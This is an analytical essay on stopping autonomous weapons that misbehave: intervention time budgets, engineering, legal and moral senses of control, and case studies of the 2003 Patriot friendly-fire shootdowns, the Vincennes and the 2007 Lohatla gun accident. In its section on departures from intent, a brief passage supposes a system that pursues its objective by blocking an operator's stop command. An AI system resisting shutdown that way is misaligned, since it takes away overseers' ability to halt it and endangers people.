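# Stopping an autonomous weapon that misbehaves, and what it means to be in control of one

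## What it takes to intervene, and three senses of control

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without a human carrying out those steps. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly as a defence against incoming missiles. Many military policies and draft treaties require that a human be able to stop the weapon if it behaves erratically or unpredictably. A stop switch helps only if somebody sees the problem, understands it and can get a signal to the weapon before the harm occurs. The requirement also rests on the word "control", which engineers, lawyers and philosophers use to mean different things.

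### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The everyday example is the radar-guided gun that defends a warship. Navies have used such guns since the 1970s, and the American Phalanx is the best known. A missile flying just above the waves leaves too little time for a crew to approve each burst of fire, so the crew sets criteria in advance and switches the gun to automatic. The radar then tracks approaching objects, a computer compares each track with the criteria, and the gun fires at those that match. People choose the criteria and when to activate the gun, but nobody chooses the particular object it hits.

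*Target Selection by Machines*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, builds its definition of autonomous weapons around that missing choice. The definition excludes software that only advises a human and weapons that carry force to a target somebody has already picked. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, similarly classes many "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target and the missile homes in on it. States negotiating in Geneva adopted a broadly similar description of autonomous weapons by consensus in September 2026.

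Military writers describe the human's role by its place in a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the cycle halts until somebody approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon runs through the cycle by itself while somebody watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can override it, because the designers provided no means or because no signal gets through. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous category. Its example of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop is the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025. The V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets when jamming has cut all radio contact.

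The same hardware can be used under more than one of these arrangements. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on what a military chooses to permit as well as on what the machine can do. By contrast, the chair of the Geneva talks told delegates that only a system's capability matters for the description agreed there, according to a United Nations transcript.

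A weapon's autonomy doesn't determine whether anyone can stop it. A homing missile with no radio receiver is not autonomous, since a human picked its target, but nobody can call it back. A sailor can switch off a ship's gun in automatic mode, even though the gun is autonomous.

### Ways of intervening

Intervention here means that a person stops, redirects or disables the weapon after it has been activated. The stop command is the signal or physical action the person uses to stop it. The command can take several forms, which place quite different requirements on the machine.

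A veto comes before the shot. The system shows the target it has selected, perhaps with a countdown, and fires unless somebody objects in time. On a screen this can look much like a request for approval, but a system that needs approval won't fire if the operator does nothing. Under a veto rule it will, even if the operator didn't respond because they were distracted, overloaded or dead.

An abort in flight requires a working link, a weapon with enough height and fuel left to turn away, and somewhere harmless for it to go. A change of mission is milder. The operator removes an area or a type of target, or shortens the patrol, and the weapon carries on with the rest. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper from the British campaign group Article 36, treats changing the mission and deactivating the weapon as separate capacities. It recommends that states reviewing a new weapon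 check whether a commander can do either once the weapon is running.

Shutdown ends the activity, but its effects vary. A ground robot stands still, a quadcopter falls on whatever is below it, and a ship whose gun shuts down loses a layer of defence. Engineers therefore have to choose a fail-safe state for the system to enter when something goes wrong, and no choice is safe in every setting. Networked weapons are also harder to shut down. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the part that finds a target, the part that validates it and the part that fires may change from one attack to the next. An operator who wants to shut such a system down first has to know which parts make it up at that moment.

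When commands fail, the remaining option is physical destruction, such as cutting the power cable or shooting the drone down. It is the only form of intervention that doesn't depend on the weapon's own electronics, and it usually requires an armed person nearby.

Self-neutralisation does not belong on this list because it requires no human act. A mine becomes harmless when its battery runs down after thirty days, for example, and a drone can disarm itself when it loses contact. Drafters sometimes treat self-neutralisation and timely deactivation as interchangeable. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva expert group, does this by joining the two with "and/or". A timer limits harm, but it cannot respond to something a human has just noticed.

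### The intervention time budget

The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The word "before" makes this a condition about time. Between the first sign of misbehaviour and the harm lies a fixed interval, the intervention time budget, and everything the human and the machine must do has to fit inside it:

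*time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect < time to harm*

Noticing means a person registers that something seems wrong. Diagnosing means working out what is happening, especially whether it is a fault or a correct attack that merely looks odd. Deciding may include asking a superior. Transmission carries the command to the weapon, and the last term is the weapon's physical response, such as pulling out of a dive.

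In an invented example, an operator supervises six loitering munitions, small armed drones that circle an area until they find a target. They are searching for lorries that carry rocket launchers. One selects a lorry three kilometres away and flies at it at 50 metres per second, so it will hit in 60 seconds. The lorry is actually carrying a folded construction crane. The first sign of trouble is that the status on the operator's screen, next to a camera picture, changes from "searching" to "attacking". The table shows how many seconds each step takes, and what happens if the same operator watches twelve munitions and needs longer to spot the change.

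| Step | Six munitions | Twelve munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 15 | 25 |
| Diagnose | 20 | 20 |
| Decide | 10 | 10 |
| Transmit | 2 | 2 |
| Take effect | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **52** | **62** |
| **Time to harm** | **60** | **60** |

With six munitions, the stop command takes effect in time to save the crane driver, with eight seconds to spare, but with twelve it takes effect two seconds too late, even though the operator makes no mistakes. The weapon, the radio link and the stop button are the same in both columns.

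An operator who meets the 60-second budget on average can still miss it on some occasions. Suppose that the 52 seconds are an average, and that the operator's times vary with standard deviations of 6 seconds for noticing, 5 for diagnosing and 2 for deciding. If the three times vary independently, their variances add up to 36 + 25 + 4 = 65, so the total has a standard deviation of about 8 seconds. If the total also follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution, it exceeds 60 seconds about 16 percent of the time.

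Designers can give operators more time to intervene by making the munition fly slower or hold for half a minute before it attacks. Commanders can reduce the time operators need by telling them to stop the attack first and diagnose the problem afterwards, which in the example cuts the total from 52 seconds to 32. But operators will then also break off attacks that were correct. A munition hunting lorries would miss a target, while a battery defending troops against missiles might fail to protect them. This dilemma bears on the American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

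The transmission time can be much larger than the other terms in the inequality. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), part of the expected military value of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where an enemy has degraded or cut communications. In those places transmission time has no upper limit, so no amount of operator training will satisfy the inequality. A stop command may therefore not reach the weapon in the very conditions that are one of the main reasons to build it.

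The time available to intervene differs enormously between weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 accept that a "timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another machine might have to perform it. That is surely right for the shortest times, but a machine that stops another machine is an automatic safeguard, which does not fulfil a policy that promises human intervention. If a weapon can attack repeatedly, there may be too little time to save the first target but ample time to save the second.

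### Three senses of control

A person who can intervene within the time budget has control in one sense of the word. In *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on self-driving cars, writes that the word makes engineers think of sensors and actuators in a real-time loop, lawyers of one party granting authority to another, and the public of runaway cars and killer robots.

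In the engineering sense, control is the ability to observe a system's state and steer it to a desired one in time. The state is the set of quantities that, together with outside influences, determines what the system does next. For the munition, it includes position, speed, operating mode and selected target. Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its state from its outputs, and controllable if some sequence of commands leads from the present state to the desired one. The time budget adds a deadline, which a person, who reacts slowly, has to meet. An autonomous weapon generally has two control loops. In the inner loop, a computer corrects the course many times a second. In the outer loop, a person checks occasionally and changes the instructions, and this loop can be useless even when the inner one works very well.

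Control in the legal sense is the power over a weapon or person that the law requires, or that makes someone answerable for what happens. What counts as control depends on the branch of law. Smith notes that commanders answer for war crimes by others only under a narrow test of "effective control", and that two international courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over an armed group before the group's acts count as its own. His most telling example is road traffic, where two treaties oblige drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. An amendment to one of them suggests that a driver still has control of an automated car if he can override it or switch it off. A driver can satisfy that rule without ever touching the switch. Lawyers often care about who holds a power rather than whether using it would work, which is what an engineer wants to know.

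In the moral sense, people control a system when its behaviour is related to human reasons in a way that makes the outcome attributable to them. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the leading version to a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an act if it came from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons for and against acting. Applied to weapons, this means roughly that if a commander decides to keep munitions out of a valley because refugees may be crossing it, and the munitions stay out, their behaviour has followed a human reason even if nobody was steering them at the time.

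Even in ordinary cases, people can have control in one sense and lack it in another. Suppose a commander studies an ammunition depot, weighs the likely harm to civilians, takes legal advice and orders the launch of a cruise missile that has no receiver for new commands. After launch, nobody has engineering control over the attack, since no human act can change the outcome. Legal control remains, because the commander had the authority to order the strike and must answer for it. Moral control mostly remains too, because the missile hits the depot for the reasons the commander weighed. If a convoy of civilians then stops beside the depot, there is a decisive reason to call off the strike, but nobody can act on it. An attack that can't be stopped can still be lawful and carefully considered, but human judgment can't affect it after launch.

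In the opposite case, a soldier has a perfect stop button but watches a stream of target symbols without knowing what they stand for. The engineering is sound, and a court may well hold somebody liable, but it is much harder to say that the attacks express anyone's reasons.

### Four ways to depart from what people intended

People want to stop a weapon when it does something they did not intend. These people include the designer who specified how the weapon should behave, the commander who ordered its use for a purpose, and the operator who runs it. The weapon's behavior can depart from what one of them intended without departing from what another intended.

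The machine may malfunction because a motor jams, a memory chip fails, or a programming error makes the software depart from its specification. In these cases, the machine fails to do what its designer intended. Engineers can establish the fault by comparing its behaviour with the specification, without asking what any commander wanted.

A machine can also work as specified when the specification doesn't capture what people meant. The munition in the example was designed to attack lorries carrying a long load at a certain angle, and it found one. It followed its designers' instructions exactly but didn't serve the commander's purpose, which was to destroy rocket launchers.

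In a harder case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Whether the swarm should hunt them one by one depends on what the commander intended, and the commander may never have considered that possibility.

An enemy may deceive the weapon with a decoy, which feeds false information to a machine that is working normally, or hijack it by sending false commands. The weapon then behaves as the enemy intends, against the intentions of its commander and operator. An enemy who has taken over the command link may also have taken over the stop command.

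The last possibility is that the system pursues its objective against its operators. This can happen without malice or a wish to survive. If software picks the action with the highest expected score, and a stop command would lower that score, it may select an action that blocks the command. The system is then still pursuing the objective its designer wrote, even though the operator now wants it to stop.

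The Department of Defense calls most of this "failure" and lists causes including malfunctions, coding errors, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list does not mention systems that resist their operators, but it is open-ended. The department calls the result an "unintended engagement", meaning one that commanders and operators did not intend, whatever the designer intended, so a weapon can meet its specification fully and still produce one.

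A weapon can be unpredictable even when it is working as designed, and a consistent defect can be predictable. A gun whose sight is always two degrees off is defective, but its operator can predict where it will shoot. A flawless munition over a town its operators know little about is unpredictable because nobody can say what it will encounter. Roff and Moyes point out that predicting outcomes depends on understanding the setting as well as the machine. The difference affects the time budget because a broken part may set off a warning light, while a weapon correctly following a poor specification shows no fault. The operator then has to notice the problem by observing what is happening around the weapon.

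### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The human role came to be called "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 paper on British policy. In their introduction, Liu and Xu credit the phrase to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who wrote an influential theory of it in 2018, but later in the same chapter they trace it to Article 36. According to Smith, the original proposal covered individual attacks and required at least adequate information, a positive human action and accountability. Others soon dropped the reference to individual attacks and spoke of control over weapon systems, or over particular functions of them.

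Roff and Moyes derive the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. They leave a great deal undecided between those two points, including how far a person may be from the act in distance or time.

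Roff and Moyes explain that the phrase was left vague deliberately, to encourage discussion and agreement among states. In 2017, Article 36 called it a "placeholder" and said that "sufficient" or "necessary" human control would also do. The group was not asking for absolute control, since people who fire existing weapons don't know exactly what will happen either. It described control as the means by which human judgment enters the machine's operation.

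The phrase "meaningful human control" was useful in diplomacy because governments that disagreed about nearly everything else could accept it, though they could mean different things by it. Smith doubts that defining the term later would help much, since a defined term keeps its other connotations. Twelve years after the phrase appeared, Liu and Xu still found no universally accepted definition. Roff and Moyes list a potential for timely intervention as one element of meaningful human control, alongside predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, and accountability. A weapon with an excellent stop command could therefore still fall short.

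## The Patriot missile batteries of 2003: a veto that failed

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires guided missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system allowed its operators to hold fire or to abort a missile already in flight, but they did neither in time.

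### A system with two modes

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, as an officer and then as a psychologist for the US Army. He describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies objects and supports the crew's decisions, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. Patriot in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, whose power over each shot is a veto.

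The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in a much more crowded sky. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's software too "brittle" for this, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

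In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to take part in each step of the interception. The Army came away confident in the system, but its record was disputed. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, while a report for a congressional committee put the share below 9 percent. The Army then cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in 1992, and says his warning had no effect.

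### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew's radar would have been the target. They sent an identification signal, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched a missile that killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

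The inquiry does not say which mode the battery was in. Its statement that the crew "launched the missile" suggests semi-automatic, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". When the inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, it means that the battery was working without a proper link to its headquarters. The mode may not have mattered much, because a crew that approves whatever the screen shows will fire the same shots as a crew that vetoes nothing.

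The computer followed its programming when it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado fitted them because it was descending towards Ali Al Salem without an identification reply. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Bode and Watts explain that programmers leave some slack because tight criteria will miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from an odd angle.

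The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry does not give a second-by-second account of that minute, but its findings can be compared with the steps of the intervention time budget.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice | The screen showed a missile and no sign of an error |
| Diagnose | The crew sent an identification signal and got no answer |
| Decide | The rules permitted self-defence, and training favoured firing early |
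| Transmit and take effect | Unused, because nobody tried to stop the attack |
| **Available** | **About one minute** |

The crew could not complete the diagnosis, however quickly they worked. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment, and a Tornado with no power to its transponder might not have answered on that channel either. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. The only check left to them gave the wrong result.

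Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But a crew that waits when a real anti-radiation missile is approaching may die, and this crew had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". In the example of the six munitions, an operator who stopped first and diagnosed later risked losing a target, whereas the Patriot crew would have risked their own lives with no evidence that the machine was wrong. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

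### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at targets before anything fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. The system could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, a person now had to approve firing, whereas the system had been set up to fire unless someone stopped it.

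On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) adds in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that Patriot radars placed close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the computers were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired.

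Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a Patriot missile flies towards a calculated intercept point, correcting its course by radio, then uses its own radar for the final approach. When this one started to search, it found no ballistic missile, only the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

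Hawley gives no figure for the time available. Once a launcher was ready, nobody had to give further approval, so the only way left to stop the missile was to abort it in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer for not doing so, which Hawley thought was unwarranted and obvious hindsight bias. He maintains that the crews did what they were trained to do, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary did not say which procedures, so it is hard to tell whether the two accounts conflict, since crews can break a written rule by doing what they have practised.

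The two shootdowns went against human intentions in different ways. The people who shot down the Tornado meant to destroy the object on their screen but were wrong about what it was. The officer whose order released the missile at the F/A-18 did not mean to fire. He had control in the legal sense, since he held the authority and the board wanted to punish him for how he used it. In the engineering sense, he had a working switch, but he either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. He therefore didn't know what the switch would do, and he caused an attack while trying to delay the decision.

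### How much trust the display deserved

On 25 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding includes this incident when he counts three cases of friendly fire in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. Hawley counts two in 11, or 18 percent, which is still a very bad rate. The Defense Science Board's figures support Hawley's count of shots by Patriot batteries, which engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft.

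Against the missiles the system did well. The board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly aircraft about, even a very accurate classifier produces a lot of false alarms. The true error rates are not public, but suppose the system had mistaken one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile:

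*false alarms = 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41*

*share of alarms that are false = 41 ÷ (41 + 9) = 82 percent*

An instructor could then have truthfully told crews that the computer was right about 999 in 1,000 friendly flights, even though four out of five missile symbols would have been wrong. With one error in 10,000 sorties, about 31 percent of the symbols would have been wrong. Software designed for heavy missile attacks has to balance false alarms against missed missiles differently, because most of what it detects is hostile. The board made a similar point when it called Patriot's protocols, displays and software a poor match for the conditions of this war.

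Some operators did have doubts, though an operator needs more than doubt to know which symbol to veto. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who was with Patriot batteries during the invasion and saw crews wondering whether a target was real or a false one generated by the computer.

### Why people leave a veto unused

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly or despite evidence against it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two experiments with more than 500 participants. People saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy combatants or civilians, and then had to say which mark one of the images had carried. A robot then gave a randomly chosen answer, and participants could change their own before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants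 changed their answers in most cases, and accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50, the level expected from guessing. These were ordinary volunteers in a simulation, so the numbers can't be applied to soldiers. But like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the participants had weak evidence of their own and a machine whose answers seemed certain.

Vigilance, or whether anybody is paying attention when the error comes, is a different problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have long known that people do badly at this. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They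 missed about 15 percent in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

Reliable automation can make monitoring worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave 24 volunteers a simulated flight in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed the same, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Other volunteers, who had only the engines to watch, caught nearly all of the failures. So people can monitor a machine if they have nothing else to do, at least during a laboratory session with frequent failures, but a Patriot crew might go for months without one.

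Operators also lose skill, or never acquire it. Hawley reports that people who only monitor a system are slower to detect an abnormal situation and slower to take over, and that their basic proficiency fades. Army training was also short and built around what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews memorised procedures and were considered ready if they could perform them. According to Bode and Watts, the decision to fire on the Tornado was made by a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The British inquiry considered the Patriot crew fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats and not on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. The lieutenant had therefore probably never practised questioning what the screen showed.

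Even a skilled and alert operator may have no basis for doubting the machine's output, as in the Tornado shootdown. Ding argues that more experienced crews would probably not have helped much, because the identification problems left very little time or information to overrule the system.

Extra time and accurate data are not enough either. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, reported a fighter descending towards them. They had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, four times as long as the Patriot crew had.

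Ding puts much of the blame on the display, which didn't show how fast a target's altitude was changing. An engineer had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anybody, and the old number may have passed to a Navy aircraft coming in to land. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have heard that the target was descending. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like an attacker.

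Telling operators to be more sceptical of machines in general would have helped the Patriot crew, who would have done better to distrust their system's classification. It might have hurt the Vincennes crew, who would have done better to trust their system's altitude reading. Operators need to know which outputs are reliable under which conditions, and the Army had not told its Patriot crews even what it knew. Ding notes that operational tests had revealed the risk that the system would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody fixed the problem or covered it in training.

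### The argument that practice has worn control down

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, see Patriot as part of a much larger pattern. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined in detail several shootdowns of civilian and military aircraft. At least 89 militaries operate air defences of this general kind. They argue, roughly, that each upgrade passes another task from the operator to the machine, and that the operator's remaining job looks small but is extremely hard. The operator must supervise a fast, complex system and catch its rare mistakes. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems in the catalogue take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, which leaves no time to deliberate. Governments still describe such arrangements as human control.

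In their view, this matters beyond air defence. When many states do something for decades and nobody objects, the practice comes to define what is appropriate, even though no government argued for it. Human control has therefore become "meaningless" in two ways. It has little effect on a particular shot, and over time less has been required for something to count as human control. Diplomats who write "human control" into a treaty may find that military practice has already set a low standard for it.

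The claim about operators is well supported, at least for Patriot. Hawley, who spent his career inside the Army's programme, reaches nearly the same conclusion. He writes that officials consider the requirement for positive human control met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He also says it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

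The claim that a norm is spreading has less support. The catalogue relies on open sources, including manufacturers' publicity, which show what a system can do but not how crews use it. The case studies are all disasters, so we can't tell from them how often an operator stopped a bad shot and nobody heard about it. Arguing that control has declined also requires a comparison with an earlier period. In 1988, the Vincennes crew had a larger part in the decision than a Patriot crew in automatic mode, but made the deadlier mistake.

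The US legal requirement that Bode and Watts cite may never have applied to Patriot. They write that since 1987 the law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences such as Patriot use lethal force, and that practice has weakened this requirement. But the text that Hawley reproduces covers strategic defences against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, soon after launch, while Patriot intercepts shorter-range missiles on their way down. If the law never applied to Patriot, the Army's use of the system isn't evidence that the Army weakened the requirement. It would also mean that the crews had no clear legal standard.

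### Training, interfaces and operating rules

The usual reply is that the operator's role failed because the Army neglected it, and that the Army can fix this. The Defense Science Board recommended more "operator involvement and control", with changes to software, displays and training. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues more generally that an interface lets a person monitor a system and override or deactivate it when other safeguards fail or circumstances change. This works only if the interface is highly usable and the operator has learned to use it well.

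Operating rules have the clearest record, and it is mixed. The standby rule adopted after the Tornado was shot down was sensible, but it relied on everyone remembering the mode, and the F/A-18 was lost as a result. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also fired at nothing else. Hawley says it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because there is often too little time to ask for permission. The rule prevented mistakes by taking the weapon out of the fight, so it provides little evidence about whether a crew can supervise one that is still in use.

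For interfaces, the best-known example is Aegis. Bode and Watts report that the Iran Air disaster led to seven years of research and to design changes that removed obvious sources of error from the Aegis displays. This is evidence that engineers can find and correct bad displays, but it doesn't show how crews perform with the new ones under fire. Some specialists still doubted that even the best-trained crew could cope with the amount of data. Puscas adds that in newer weapons that use machine learning, displays that explain the software's reasoning may help operators judge when to trust it, but they also give operators more to take in, which can itself weaken control.

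Ding argues that letting operators shape a system from the beginning would prevent many accidents. In his account, the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, tested whether operators could meet the demands of the Patriot's software only when it was too late to change the basic design. His positive example is the planning software that the US Air Force used to evacuate more than 120,000 people from Kabul in 2021. When the software could not handle the number of flights, its developers fixed it within 12 hours with help from the people using it. But this was one operation with a scheduling tool, whose users did not have to decide within a minute whether to believe it. Ding himself warns that the approach may not suit systems where the stakes are higher.

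Experiments offer modest support for training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always enough to be sure of catching a wrong one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers are similar, a short course might make them trust AI more without making them better at judging when to trust it.

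The Army has tried some of this. Hawley credits it with accepting that the system is not always right, adding oversight of firing decisions, and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications in scenarios like those of 2003. But when he wrote in 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and its personnel system still moved operators on before they became truly proficient. He would keep automatic mode, since people could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles, but he wants crews who have practised on difficult cases and know from experience when the machine is likely to be wrong. In operational tests of upgraded Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when operators faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

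## Machines that moved without being told: a gun at Lohatla in 2007 and US Navy drone boats in 2025

In October 2007, a gun malfunctioned at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla and killed nine soldiers. Those standing near it had a second or two at most to react, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to change their minds. The gun was in manual mode, and the army's inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part, though many people know the accident as a robot cannon turning on its own side. The US Navy had two much less serious accidents with drone boats in 2025. In one, a boat suddenly accelerated while under tow, and in the other, a boat ran into one that had stalled.

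### What happened at Lohatla

The gun was a Mark V, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun designed by the Swiss company Oerlikon. A radar and a computer can aim it at aircraft, or its crew can aim it by hand. On 12 October 2007, eight of these guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, facing north, at the Combat Training Centre at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the statement the defence minister gave to parliament four days later, is the fullest official account. The battery was using live ammunition for the first time, against ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. A safety officer was in charge. Earlier that week, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without an accident.

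Lekota told parliament that the gun has two firing modes. In electric mode the barrels move freely within boundaries that a computer enforces. In manual mode the crew sights the gun on a target and clamps the barrel in place. All eight guns were in manual mode. People had chosen the targets and aimed at them, so the gun was not operating as an autonomous weapon at the time.

Soon after the firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other seven went on firing, which Lekota described as normal drill. When the crew started firing it again, the gun swung all the way to the left, until it pointed along the line, and one barrel fired a burst. The shells hit the next gun and killed or wounded soldiers at the guns beyond it. Nine people died and 15 were injured.

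The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported in *9 killed in army horror* that the gun spun through 360 degrees and fired hundreds of shells until it had emptied two 250-round magazines. They wrote that an officer tried to shut it down but couldn't because "the computer gremlin had taken over". Lekota's account contradicts most of this. He described a single swing and a burst of at most 20 shots from one barrel, and said that each magazine holds 137 rounds.

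The story that the officer tried to stop the gun is poorly supported. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeats it in nearly the same words and credits another newspaper, so the two reports probably have the same source. Lekota did not mention any attempt to stop the gun. Hosken and colleagues also wrote that the officer had gone forward to help clear the jam, so she may well have been beside the gun when it fired and had no time to act.

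### How long the burst lasted

The published figures for the burst disagree, although they all originate with Lekota. His written statement gives 15 to 20 shots "in under a second". Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), which reports the speech, gives the same number of shots in one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. These figures can be checked against the gun's rate of fire, which is about 550 rounds a minute per barrel.

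| Account | Shots | Duration | Implied rounds per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekota | 15–20 | Under 1 second | More than 900–1,200 |
| Mail & Guardian | 15–20 | 1/8 second | 7,200–9,600 |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 240 |

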